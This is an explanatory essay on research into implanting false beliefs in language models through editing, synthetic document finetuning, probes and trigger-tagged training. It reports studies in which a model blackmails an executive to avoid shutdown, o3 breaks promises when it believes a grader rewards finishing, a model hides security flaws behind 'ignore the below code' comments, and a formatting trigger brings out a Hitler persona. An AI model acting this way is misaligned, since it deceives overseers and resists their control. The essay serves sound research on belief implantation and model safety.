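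But written reasoning can also spread a mistake. When other agents gave Qwen2.5 a wrong answer, asking it to reason first increased its loss of accuracy on poorly connected facts from 26% to 32%. Reasoning brings more information together, but the model may still rely on the wrong information or leave out the relevant fact. For example, a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F could reason carefully about flour and eggs without considering the temperature.

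## What happens when a false fact is trained into a language model?

The natural gaps in a model's knowledge are hard to study because nobody knows in advance which facts it will fail to connect. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a chosen falsehood into a model and comparing the result with an unaltered copy.

### Prompts and direct edits

The simplest method is to state the falsehood in the prompt. Slocum and colleagues gave this method a good chance of success by having Claude write 20 prompts for each false claim, all as convincing as possible, and using the one that worked best. But a prompt doesn't change the weights, so the model keeps whatever it learned about the truth.

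Direct edits change the weights that store a fact. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, an editing method that first looks for those weights. They gave a model a phrase such as "The Space Needle is in", garbled the name so that the model stopped answering "Seattle", then restored its original internal activity one piece at a time. They used the pieces that brought the answer back to work out where to make the edit. MEMIT, a later method from the same group, could edit thousands of facts at once.

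Slocum and colleagues tested AlphaEdit, which builds on MEMIT but tries harder to leave everything else alone. Suppose one part of the network multiplies the activity it receives by a table of weights, W. Let k be the activity for the subject of the edit, such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking", and let v be the activity that leads to "450°F". AlphaEdit looks for a change to the weights, Δ, that at least roughly satisfies two conditions:

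- (W + Δ)k = v
- ΔK = 0, where K contains the activity from a large sample of other text (20,000 passages from Wikipedia in this study)

The second condition means that (W + Δ)K = WK, so the edit doesn't affect how this part of the network handles the other text.

Model editing comes close to creating an isolated belief by design, since it changes the model's response to one subject and protects its responses to others. But some of those other responses should change too. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues called these further changes ripple effects. For example, a model edited to identify Jack Depp as Johnny Depp's son should also identify him as the brother of Johnny's daughter, Lily-Rose. Cohen's team tested the editing methods of the time on about 5,000 edits and found that they often changed the target fact without changing its consequences. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better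 than any of the editing methods.

AlphaEdit had similar trouble in Slocum and colleagues' study, partly because it works on single associations, so the researchers had to break each story they wanted to implant into one-sentence edits. A short sentence like "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" didn't identify the amendment, but a longer one blurred the activity pattern AlphaEdit needed to find. Making many differently worded edits for each claim didn't reliably help.

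### Synthetic document finetuning

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) instead imitates the way a model learns most of its true beliefs, which is by training on many documents that take them for granted. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, set out the procedure:

1. Write a detailed description of a world in which the false claim is true.
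2. Summarise the description as a list of key facts.
3. For each key fact, have a language model think of types of document that might mention it, such as a cookery textbook or a news article.
4. Have it turn each type into ideas for specific documents, and write several documents for each idea.
5. Have it criticise and rewrite every document, removing contradictions and obvious mistakes such as "[Name here]".
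6. Train the target model to predict the text of these documents, as if they were part of its original training data.

Wang and colleagues first reported that the rewriting step made a large difference. In June 2025, they found that a bug had exaggerated its benefit. The model writing the first drafts had never received the description of the false world, so its drafts sometimes contradicted that description. After they fixed the bug, rewriting helped only modestly.

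Slocum and colleagues used a version of this procedure on Llama 3.3 70B, usually implanting one claim at a time. They mixed the 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a marker at the start of each synthetic document, which made the model less likely to bring up the falsehood in unrelated conversations. The synthetic documents totaled about 20 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and cost around $80 per claim to generate.

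The documents don't have to look real for a model to believe them. The original Llama model rated many of them as obviously machine-written, but still came to believe them after training. Whether they quoted famous experts, invented ones or nobody made no difference. Slocum and colleagues also added a notice to every document that its purpose was to make language models believe something false. This weakened the most absurd beliefs but had little or no effect on the others. Stating the claim clearly and consistently across the documents mattered much more.

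### Four kinds of falsehood

The main tests used 24 claims, which Slocum and colleagues divided into four classes according to how strongly the model should resist them.

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the training data ends | 5 | The United States abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |
| Events before the training data ends | 5 | In 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution |
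| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until the age of three or four |
| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | The Berlin Wall was a hoax by Western intelligence agencies |

The egregious class includes the inverse cube law of gravity and the claim that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places, which is similar to Yudkowsky's false sum. It also includes the documents' bad advice about cakes, which was to bake them at 450°F and to use frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.

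Slocum and colleagues could partly predict how successfully training would implant each false claim. Before training, they gave the model multiple-choice questions and recorded how much probability it assigned to the false answers. That probability explained nearly 60% of the variation across the 24 claims in most of their measures of success. The model's own ratings of how plausible each claim was were weaker predictors.

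### Does the falsehood affect other answers?

One of the subtle falsehoods was that traders unconsciously favour prices linked to the Fibonacci sequence. The documents credited this discovery to an invented researcher, Dr Elena Marconi. Without mentioning Fibonacci, Slocum and colleagues then asked models whether a finance degree should include more mathematics or more psychology and neuroscience.

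The SDF model recommended psychology and neuroscience, citing Marconi's research. The model with the falsehood in its prompt gave almost the same answer. The AlphaEdit model listed the merits of both options and suggested a mixture, without using the false claim.

The researchers also asked for a rough estimate of the yearly tuition revenue from courses combining psychology and finance in the north-eastern United States. The SDF model estimated $66 million and gave the false discovery as one reason for the demand. The prompted and AlphaEdit models both estimated about $23 million. The difference is weak evidence because these are single estimates and the prompted model also mentioned the discovery. But the SDF model clearly used the falsehood in a calculation several steps removed from it.

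Models also usually used the falsehood when answering indirectly related questions if it came from a prompt or SDF, but usually not if it came from AlphaEdit. Prompting and SDF worked well in practical tasks such as writing code, except with egregious claims.

The SDF models were responding to more than particular words. Their training documents were all in English, but they believed the claims about as often when questioned in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean as in English. Adding up to ten distracting clauses to a question didn't weaken the beliefs either. A reflex, like answering "555" to one exact question, would probably have been easier to disrupt.

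### Does it survive a challenge?

A model might use a false claim only because it came up and nothing in the task gave a reason to question it. So Slocum and colleagues also questioned the models after warning them that their training had included something false.

About 59% of Kansas voters rejected the amendment. When asked about the vote, the SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted and AlphaEdit models gave the correct result. Across the claims, the warning reduced the SDF models' belief only slightly but reduced the prompted models' belief substantially.

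Next, a second AI, Claude 4 Sonnet, argued against the false claim over four turns. SDF models usually kept their position and often tried to persuade Claude, whereas prompted models often gave theirs up. In the Kansas debate, however, Claude mostly attacked the details of the false story, for example by arguing that such a narrow win couldn't have changed the law so quickly. A model can answer that objection without confronting the real result.

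In a separate test, the SDF models maintained the claims even when presented with true facts that conflicted with them. They often replied that the matter required "a nuanced understanding" and left the contradiction unresolved.

Documents were much more persuasive than arguments. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the SDF models' belief in the falsehood fell substantially. When the search returned the false account instead, the original model often accepted it, even though it had learned the truth in training. The two effects were about equally strong for most types of claim. So the implanted beliefs weren't isolated from evidence, and seemed about as easy to overturn as the model's true beliefs.

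A model may defend a false claim against argument without believing it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* points out that the usual tests can't distinguish a model that believes something from one that is role-playing. It suggests testing harmful beliefs, since a model might stop role-playing if someone could get hurt. Slocum and colleagues ran a similar test, putting models in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. A model they had told to pretend often dropped the falsehood. On subtle claims and events before the end of the training data, the SDF models were much more likely than the pretending model to keep it.

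Wang and colleagues tried something similar with dangerous knowledge. They fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku on false instructions for making weapons and drugs, then used a prompt containing 400 examples to get past its safety training. The model almost always gave the false instructions. For example, its recipe for a petrol bomb used orange juice, baking soda and crushed mint. The fine-tuning made the model less dangerous when misused, but this doesn't show that the correct instructions were gone from its weights. Wang and colleagues note that a little more training can often recover knowledge that other methods were meant to remove.

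Sutradhar and Roger found that training can also make prompting with false facts more effective. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about many false facts, putting each fact in a labelled part of the prompt before its documents. They then put a new false fact in the same place and asked simple questions about it. The model used the new fact without citing the prompt in 9% of answers before this training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

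These beliefs were still weaker than those from ordinary SDF. The model changed its answer more often than an SDF-trained model when a user asked it to reconsider and then said that authoritative sources disagreed. The method also did worse than SDF at implanting falsehoods about events after the end of the training data, which are the easiest for SDF to implant. Sutradhar and Roger think the model attributed this information to the prompt because it had no other knowledge of those events.

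### More thinking, larger models and further training

If general reasoning exposes falsehoods, a model that thinks for longer should be more likely to find them. Slocum and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. They implanted six claims and told the model to look critically for contradictions with its other knowledge. They varied how much it thought, for example by asking for up to 30 steps or telling it to imagine that it had a whole working day.

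Longer reasoning made almost no difference. The model switched between the true and false claims while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it did, it usually switched to the true claim if the false one was egregious, but to the false claim if it was more plausible.

Slocum and colleagues suspect that the models had not learned to question their own firm beliefs, because their training didn't reward it. The test also stopped at 1,200 tokens, or about two pages of text, because the model had begun to repeat itself. A newer model that can reason productively for much longer might do better.

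Slocum and colleagues also tested models with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights, and the larger ones believed the false claims at least as much as the smaller ones. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, the largest and most capable model had the strongest false beliefs. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from the same amount of fine-tuning.

From Yudkowsky's argument, we would expect the opposite, at least for falsehoods that conflict with a lot of other knowledge. But a model's size is an imperfect measure of the ability he means, which is finding general principles and applying them to unfamiliar problems. A larger model may have learned more physics and still not use it to check a claim in its training documents.

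Teaching a model about synthetic document finetuning (SDF) didn't keep it from believing false claims implanted that way. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 rewordings of Wang and colleagues' article about SDF, then used SDF as usual to implant false claims. The model believed the claims as much as a model without this preparation did.

Wang and colleagues also found no loss of belief in the implanted claims after training SDF models on unrelated mathematics problems with worked solutions. This is some evidence that the beliefs are stable, though the problems may never have conflicted with the claims. Training the gravity model on the motion of the planets would be a harder test.

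### The inverse cube law

Gravity shows what such a conflict would involve. In a circular orbit of radius r, a planet moving at speed v accelerates towards the Sun at a rate of v²/r. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, then for some constant c:

1. v²/r = c/r³, so v = √c/r.
2. The planet travels 2πr in each orbit, which takes 2πr/v = 2πr²/√c.
3. The length of a planet's year is therefore proportional to r².

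Saturn is about 9.5 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so under the false law its year should last about 9.5² ≈ 90 Earth years. Its real year lasts about 29, as the inverse square law predicts. A model that accepted the false law but knew the length of Saturn's year would have enough information to find the mistake.

The description of the false world can resolve some of these conflicts in advance. Slocum and colleagues point out that it can specify whether the Earth's year has a different length or some other mechanism keeps it the same. Without such details, the documents might contradict each other.

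Their gravity model used the false law in problems but could reject it when criticising a text. It also relied on the false law to estimate how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Wang and colleagues had earlier seen a similar inconsistency in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which rejected the false law when shown descriptions of both the true and false laws.

The request for criticism gave a strong hint by saying that the text came from a model with some false beliefs. But the Kansas model received the same hint and failed to find its mistake. It criticized a minor detail of the abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed. So the hint wasn't enough by itself, and the gravity model must still have had some access to the correct law of gravity.

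Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the two beliefs could stay separate within a single conversation. They got a model to give the false answer, asked it to criticise that answer, and then asked the original question again. When the false claim was egregious, the model was much less likely to repeat it at the end. This fits Bendaña and Mandelbaum's merging theory, at least within one conversation.

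In some cases, the models found more mistakes when told that another model had written the text than when told that they had written it themselves. Whether a model accesses the truth may therefore depend on who it thinks made the claim, as well as on the kind of task.

Wang and colleagues found an even sharper difference between how a model acts and what it judges to be true. They fine-tuned a model to believe that human reviewers always skip computer code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". They then told the model to hide security flaws in its code. It sometimes placed one of these comments before the flaws, as if it expected reviewers to skip them. But when shown the true and false accounts of what reviewers do together, it almost always identified the true one.

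By Stalnaker's definition, the model seems to believe the false claim while it is writing code, because it acts in a way that would achieve its aim if the claim were true. But simply stating the claim in the prompt produced the same behaviour. The model may just have tried a trick it had come across, without much confidence that it would work.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Truth probes can test belief without relying on a model's answers. The probes in this study were linear, meaning they multiply each number in the model's activity by a fixed weight and add up the results. A high total means "true" and a low one means "false". Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 simple statements about things such as companies and plants, then applied it to the implanted claims.

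For most claims, the probe classified the falsehood as true and the original fact as false. Egregious claims were the main exception. This happened in both SDF and prompted models, even though the prompted models often abandoned the claims under pressure. The probe may therefore respond partly to what a model is temporarily treating as true. When Slocum and colleagues warned the models that they had learned something false, the probe's readings changed more in the prompted models than in the SDF models.

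Slocum and colleagues also designed a stricter test for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 subjects they hadn't altered for comparison. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. They call these probes adversarial because their training included examples of implanted falsehoods.

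The adversarial probes detected most of the falsehoods, but they missed every SDF claim about events after the training data ends and three of the five about events before then. A linear probe could not distinguish the model's representations of these missed claims from its representations of true facts it had learned. The probes detected the subtle and egregious claims, including subtle ones that the model had kept affirming when questioned.

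The probes may have caught these claims by detecting traces of the training process, rather than because the model secretly disbelieved them. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages did, probably because they presented the false claims as remarkable discoveries. Slocum and colleagues found that one probe relied partly on whether the model's internal activity resembled text about normal or unusual things. It also relied on similarity to hypothetical scenarios, which could be a sign of doubt or another effect of how the documents were written.

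The 20 implanted truths control for this problem, because a probe that only detected synthetic documents would misclassify them as false. When Slocum and colleagues removed these truths from the probe's training, the probe caught more of the false claims about earlier events, so traces of the training process evidently help with detection. The control reduces the problem but may not remove it, because a language model can write different kinds of documents for a true claim than for an absurd one.

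### Does a convincing belief have to spread?

Comparing AlphaEdit with SDF suggests that a falsehood can be isolated or believed, but not both. AlphaEdit changed only particular associations, and the model often seemed to be repeating a phrase. SDF produced beliefs that the model defended and used, but these also affected its advice, calculations and code.

The difference also appeared within SDF. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how diverse they were. When every document was a rewording of the original description of the false world, the model gave the false answer to direct questions about as often as usual, but was much less likely to use the falsehood in indirectly related tasks. Training on repetitive documents therefore seems to make the falsehood more isolated but less like an ordinary belief.

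However, the falsehoods may have spread partly because the documents spelled out their implications. The description of each false world included background, supporting arguments and possible consequences. The Fibonacci description mentioned brain scans of traders and hedge funds that profited from the discovery, so the model didn't have to infer that neuroscience might be useful in finance. A falsehood that a model learned from one bad web page might stay isolated simply because nobody had written out its consequences.

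A falsehood also needs less isolation from a model's other beliefs if it conflicts with few of them. One of the claims was that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer to join the LIV Golf league in 2022. A model could believe this as firmly as it believes anything and still be right about almost everything else. The inverse cube law has far more consequences, and the model's belief in it was much less secure. Slocum and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that a capable model can sincerely hold a false belief, but weaker evidence that it can hold one that contradicts much of what it knows.

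Training a model to pretend kept falsehoods separate from its other beliefs much more reliably. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a false claim was true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answer, even for plausible claims. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary beliefs. A notice that the documents were false didn't have this effect, so the separation apparently depended on giving the model a role to play.

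## Can an implanted falsehood be kept where it was put?

Researchers who implant a false belief want the model to act on it, but they usually want its other beliefs to stay the same. This matters most for two uses. One is finding out what a model would do if it were wrong about one thing in its situation, which researchers can't learn if the training changes other things too. The other is replacing a model's dangerous knowledge with falsehoods without making it wrong about related safe subjects.

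### False beliefs about a grader

Many models learn partly by trial and error, with an automated grader scoring their answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such models do what they think the grader rewards instead of what their developers want. Ordinary behaviour rarely reveals this, because graders mostly reward what developers want. So the researchers used SDF to give two copies of a model opposite beliefs. One copy was taught that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other was taught the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between finishing a coding task and keeping an explicit promise.

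A late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model seems to have become more sensitive to the grader's preferences as training went on. That conclusion holds only if the documents used to implant these beliefs changed what the models believed about the grader's preferences and nothing else that matters.

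In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues implanted a belief about what only one authority preferred, and it spread to other authorities. They trained one test model to please OpenAI's leadership, then trained it on documents about an invented EU law that favoured a compact way of building lists in code. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and used that method in its code. The researchers call this belief transfer.

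Belief transfer may be a flaw in SDF, but it may also be sensible reasoning. If a grader rewards a style of code, users probably like that style. Preventing such inferences would make the implanted belief less of a belief. The researchers instead implanted the belief that a second authority had the opposite preference, so that the model had no reason to assume the two agreed. The method then correctly identified which authority they had trained each of three test models to please.

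Both kinds of training still had a cruder side effect, in that the early version of o3 broke its promise less often than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more salient to the model, regardless of which authority was supposed to prefer it.

### Falsehoods in place of dangerous knowledge

Wang and colleagues got a model to give false weapons instructions by training it on a detailed, consistent false account. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study that removed texts about biological threats from models' training data, tried something similar on a larger scale and failed. It had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite a collection of biology papers in two versions, one with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and the other with radical changes that repeatedly brought in high-school cell biology.

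Adding these papers to the training data did not clearly work better than just removing the dangerous texts. Models trained on the false papers often scored higher on questions about the real subject. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology writing helped the models guess the answers to test questions. They also suspect that Claude, which rewrote the papers one at a time, never produced a coherent false account for the models to believe. If they are right, a model can learn something about a dangerous subject from false text about it, even if it doesn't believe the text.

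### Neighbouring beliefs

A small experiment published online measured how far three egregious falsehoods from Wang and colleagues' work on SDF spread in two Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights. For each falsehood, the experimenter wrote 20 statements that would be more likely if the falsehood were true. For example, if astronomers had discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024, schools would probably have updated their science lessons. A truth probe estimated the probability each model assigned to the statements before and after training. The table shows the average changes in percentage points.

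| Implanted claim | 3B: the claim | 3B: related statements | 8B: the claim | 8B: related statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice about baking cakes | +53 | +27 | +38 | −2 |
| A new dwarf planet in 2024 | +5 | +5 | +9 | −6 |
| The answers to sums depend on where you are | +21 | +10 | +54 | +16 |

The smaller model's beliefs about unrelated subjects, such as how long sloths can hold their breath, also changed, while the larger model's mostly didn't. The larger model's belief about cakes looks isolated from inference, since the claim's probability on the probe rose a lot and the probabilities of its consequences didn't. But the claim still reached only 47%, so the model may not have believed it firmly enough to draw conclusions from it.

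The probe's results are also doubtful, because the probe gave the nonexistent dwarf planet a 94% probability in the smaller model before any training.

Before training, the 8B model's average probability for plainly true statements was 88 points higher than for plainly false ones. Training on falsehoods shrank the gap to between 67 and 78 points, while training on ordinary dialogue left it unchanged. The experimenter concluded that training on false facts makes a model worse at telling truth from falsehood in general. But training on mathematics problems also shrank the gap, to 75 points, so the change may have had more to do with unfamiliar material than with falsehood.

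### Too quiet or too loud

An implanted falsehood can also be too confined. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, report that models often recalled an implanted fact when asked about it directly but did not use it while working on a task. For example, a model might correctly recall the implanted claim that EU regulators prefer a certain way of handling errors, but not apply it when asked to reorganise a TypeScript program.

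Højmark and Scheurer tried to make the models recall the falsehood more often. They removed the marker that Slocum and colleagues had put at the start of each document, and in some experiments they removed the ordinary web pages too. They also wrote documents about the same kind of work as the test, such as reorganising TypeScript programs. Putting the test's instructions at the start of the training documents worked best, but it made some models produce text that resembled web pages instead of responding as assistants.

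The documents had other side effects. Between 2% and 10% of answers from one OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, ran on into random text because the model had partly lost the ability to end its answers. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and instruction-following also fell. The name "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times in the documents Claude wrote for the researchers before they started giving it a list of things to avoid.

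### Losing track of what is real

Anthropic has seen invented material spread beyond an experiment by accident. An early version of one of its models sometimes mentioned Jones Foods, a chicken company supposedly involved in its training. The company existed only in fictional scenarios from Anthropic's earlier research.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found a more general problem, which they call reality drift. They asked models questions such as "Is Harry Potter real or fictional?" and compared the probabilities of the two answers. The original Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real, and the Tyrell Corporation, the company in *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance. After SDF on unrelated documents about AI systems with hidden habits, such as promoting animal welfare, these figures rose to 55% and 53%.

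Truth probes also showed the model separating real things from invented ones less clearly. This was mainly because real things came to seem less real in the probe readings, while the readings for invented things hardly changed. In the model's answers, the difference shrank because invented things came to seem more real.

Nutter and colleagues think the damage comes from disturbing post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They avoid it with a method called grafting:

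1. Take a copy of the model from before post-training.
2. Train it on the synthetic documents, and record the resulting change in its weights, Δ.
3. Add Δ to the weights of the finished assistant, θ_post, to get θ_post + Δ.

If θ_base is the weights before post-training, this sum equals θ_base + Δ + (θ_post − θ_base). So grafting imitates a model that learned the falsehood first and then went through post-training, without repeating the post-training.

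They tested grafting on five false claims in Qwen3-14B. The scores below are out of 100. "Real minus invented" shows how much more real the model considered real things than invented ones, and "Decisiveness" shows how strongly it preferred one item to another.

| Model | Belief in the claims | Capability | Real minus invented | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 79 | 87 | 65 |
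| Ordinary SDF | 93 | 64 | 67 | 31 |
| Ordinary SDF, stopped early | 84 | 66 | 60 | 33 |
| Grafted | 82 | 78 | 81 | 60 |

The model whose training was stopped early believed the claims about as strongly as the grafted one but suffered much more damage, so most of the damage doesn't come from believing something false. In a separate experiment, Nutter and colleagues trained a model on synthetic documents and then ran their own modest post-training on it. The model firmly believed in the invented things from its documents, but its belief in other invented things rose by only 5 points.

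Slocum and colleagues' marker reduced reality drift too. It lowered the average probability that an ordinary SDF model gave to unrelated invented things from 59% to 28%. But the model also showed the trained behaviour less often, as Højmark and Scheurer would have expected. In Llama 3.3 70B, grafting also made the trained behaviour much weaker than ordinary SDF did.

### A belief with a switch

Sutradhar and Roger tried to build a confined belief directly, by making a single model that would believe any fact placed inside a tag in its prompt and return to normal when the tag was removed. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with each document's fact in the tag. After training on 10,000 facts, the model used new tagged facts without citing the prompt in 86% of its answers to simple questions, up from 9% before training.

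The model could reason from these claims as well as repeat them. When the tag contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995 and the model was asked how old the company was, it used that date, assumed the year was 2023, and answered 28.

Whether the model believed the falsehoods only when the tag was present depended on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. Sutradhar and Roger tried three rates, and all three produced the same belief when the tag was present. Without the tag, the model's beliefs stayed at their original level only at the lowest rate, while both higher rates made it believe the falsehoods there too.

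The mixture of training data mattered too. A model trained only on the documents produced the falsehoods in 56% of tests without the tag, even at the lowest rate. To prevent this, the researchers added ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or a tag containing an irrelevant fact, each paired with the original model's answer. The resulting model was also better at recognizing invented things. It gave them a 12% chance of being real, compared with 34% after ordinary SDF and 1% in the original model.

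The beliefs were less robust than those from ordinary SDF, but somewhat resistant to challenge. After a user challenged it twice, the model still held the false belief in 47% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for the original model with the same facts in its prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief inside the model. They used the method behind Anthropic's work on Claude's workspace, which translates internal activity into words the model is inclined to say. They counted how many of the ten strongest words at each point meant something like "false" or "wrong". The original model averaged 0.53 such words just after reading a false fact in the tag and 0.01 after a true one. The trained model averaged 0.01 in both cases.

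This change partly spread beyond the tag. When Sutradhar and Roger put plainly false statements in the prompt without a tag, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to about 0.3 in the trained ones. The trained models seem to react less to falsehoods in their prompts generally, though they reacted least to those inside the tag.

### Training against the measure

The trained model still sometimes mentioned that a fact came from its prompt, so Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of trial-and-error training that rewarded it for using the fact without ever mentioning the tag, even in its written reasoning. This raised its scores, which on some tests nearly matched those from ordinary SDF.

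But they measured belief partly by whether the model avoided mentioning the tag. They warn that the model may have learned to leave the tag out without believing the facts any more than before. In one failed run, the model got a perfect but misleading belief rate because it stopped writing out nearly all of its reasoning, which left little room to mention the tag.

The internal word count gives some independent evidence, because the model wasn't trained against it. After the extra stage, the model was more likely to abandon a fact under challenge if words like "false" had been more active while it answered. There was no such relationship before that stage. The word count may therefore reflect some hidden doubt, but it isn't reliable enough to determine whether the model believes a fact.

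### Belief or obedience?

A model with a tag stores in its weights a general habit of treating whatever is in the tag as true. Each new falsehood is only in the prompt and lasts only as long as the prompt does. In Elga and Rayo's terms, the tag is an access condition, so the falsehood is isolated by context. But while the tag is there, the model can still draw inferences from the falsehood. When told that Tom Hanks had retired to make pottery in Maine, the model put his studio in the town of Waldoboro and called it Hanks Pottery.

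Someone who was only playing along could invent those details too. Norby describes a man who talks about a gold tooth to keep a conversation going, and he can draw conclusions from it without believing in it. The low count of words like "false" is the best evidence that the small model was doing more than playing along. Sturgeon and colleagues found that describing a character in the prompt changed what a model said but only slightly changed how it represented truth. The tag training seems to have changed more than what the model said, although the two studies used different methods to read the models.

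Obedience better explains the behavior of the larger Qwen3.6-27B. After training on 1,000 or more facts, it went along with about 90% of new ones, but in at most 20% of cases it did so without citing the prompt. It generally kept track of where the information had come from. If more capable models are better at tracking sources, a switchable belief may be harder to create in them, though Sutradhar and Roger haven't tested a larger model.

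The larger model also gave disappointing results in the kind of test that motivated the research. It played an email assistant that discovers an executive is about to shut it down and could blackmail him over an affair. The researchers added a statement that the mailbox was a real company account, to see whether a model that believed this would behave differently. The model blackmailed the executive in 8 of 120 runs with the statement in the tag and in 13 of 120 without the statement. This isn't a clear difference, and the model had rarely suspected a test even without the statement, so the statement had little suspicion to remove.

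### Why exceptions are hard to learn

Training can make a model wrong about something that none of its training examples mention. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which it was asked to name a bird species and gave a name from the 19th century. The model then behaved as if it lived in that century, and when asked how many states the United States has, it said 38.

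It could have learned to be old-fashioned only about birds. Betley and colleagues explain why it didn't by comparing training to Bayesian reasoning, in which

P(H | D) ∝ P(D | H) × P(H)

Here D is the training data and H is a way the model might behave. A model that always acts as if it is in the 19th century and one that is old-fashioned only about birds are about equally likely to produce old bird names. P(D | H) is therefore about the same for both, so which behaviour the model learns depends on P(H), which is how natural each behaviour was for the model before this training. GPT-4.1's earlier training data included many texts by people from the 19th century, and probably none by people who wrote as if they were from that century only when naming birds.

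If the general behaviour starts out 100 times as likely as the exception, more bird names won't change that ratio. But if the training data also include modern answers to other questions, each ten times as likely under the exception, two of these would make the behaviours equally likely, and a third would make the exception ten times as likely. Betley and colleagues can explain a result only after the fact and can't predict how a new set of examples will generalise. Still, their explanation fits Sutradhar and Roger's results, because their falsehoods stayed inside the tag only once they had shown the model plenty of ordinary behaviour outside it.

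Betley and colleagues used the same approach to confine a whole character. They trained a model on data that was 97% ordinary helpful answers. The rest were answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, written in distinctive formatting. The model then behaved like Hitler when the formatting was present and normally when it wasn't. Here the hidden material was in the weights, so training can store something that only one kind of prompt brings out.

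### Facts that nobody wrote down

The Hitler data also show that a model can infer what its trainers left out. The 90 details, such as a liking for Wagner, were each harmless and true of many people. No example named Hitler, but the model identified him from the combined details.

When someone replaces a truth in a model with a falsehood, the truth may return. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model could recover a fact that appeared nowhere in its training data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and a city identified only as "City 50337". One example put the city 16,900 km from Sydney, which places it somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second distance usually leaves two possible places, and a third can decide between them.

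The model had to combine this evidence during training, since the later questions contained no distances. It could still often say that City 50337 was Paris, name the country, and describe what people eat there, without writing out any reasoning. In other tests, models trained only on the results of coin tosses could say how biased a coin was. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks both attempted.

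These models are now old, and their success was uneven. GPT-3.5 never learned some of the mathematical functions it saw examples of. It had about 5,000 training examples for each mysterious city, all on the same subject, whereas real evidence about a withheld fact is likely to be thinner and more scattered. Treutlein and colleagues left open whether models could infer more complicated facts this way.

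Removing all the evidence would be difficult. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted material often appears inside otherwise harmless documents, so deleting whole documents loses a lot of good data. The paper filters individual words and word fragments instead. But that wouldn't necessarily help with City 50337, where every distance is harmless by itself.

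The remaining evidence could also lead the model to learn less from the false documents. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models learned more from sources that the rest of their training data confirmed than from sources it contradicted. So to keep a model believing that cakes bake at 450°F, its trainers might have to check oven manuals and bakery accounts as well as cookbooks.

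## Can a value be isolated more easily than a fact?

A model can learn from an oven manual that cakes don't bake at 450°F, but it can't learn from any manual that wanting to bake as many cakes as possible is a mistake. Yudkowsky, who thinks this difference is very important, argues in his list for MIRI that there is roughly one right answer to what the world is like, and that training pushes a system towards it by correcting wrong predictions. Goals have no single right answer, and a system can pursue many different goals while predicting the world perfectly.

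Suppose two AIs learn to run bakeries. One wrongly believes that customers buy more cake when it rains, so it bakes too much on wet days and the leftovers lower its score. The other cares about a tidy kitchen instead of profit. During its training, tidy kitchens happen to be the most profitable, so it scores well, and it makes no false predictions for training to correct. After training, it turns down a contract that would double the bakery's profits but fill the kitchen with boxes.

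Yudkowsky's example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured our ancestors only for passing on their genes. Their descendants learned enough about the world to reach the Moon, but they also invented contraception, which lets them avoid passing on their genes. He concludes that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good intentions will.

No evidence counts against a value, which is a reason to expect an odd value to last. It is not a reason to expect the value to stay narrow, because a value isolated from evidence can still influence everything the AI does. Yudkowsky expects corrigibility, which would be an exception among an AI's goals, to be as hard to maintain as a false belief about a sum.

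Training can also change a value that no evidence can refute. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a toy model in which the reward didn't depend on a certain trait. The trait still became more common if it tended to accompany well-rewarded actions, and less common if it tended to accompany poorly rewarded ones. Training couldn't change the trait if no action displayed it. So the second baker would probably have become less keen on tidiness if it had lost points for tidying during training.

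### Why a narrow fault might become a general one

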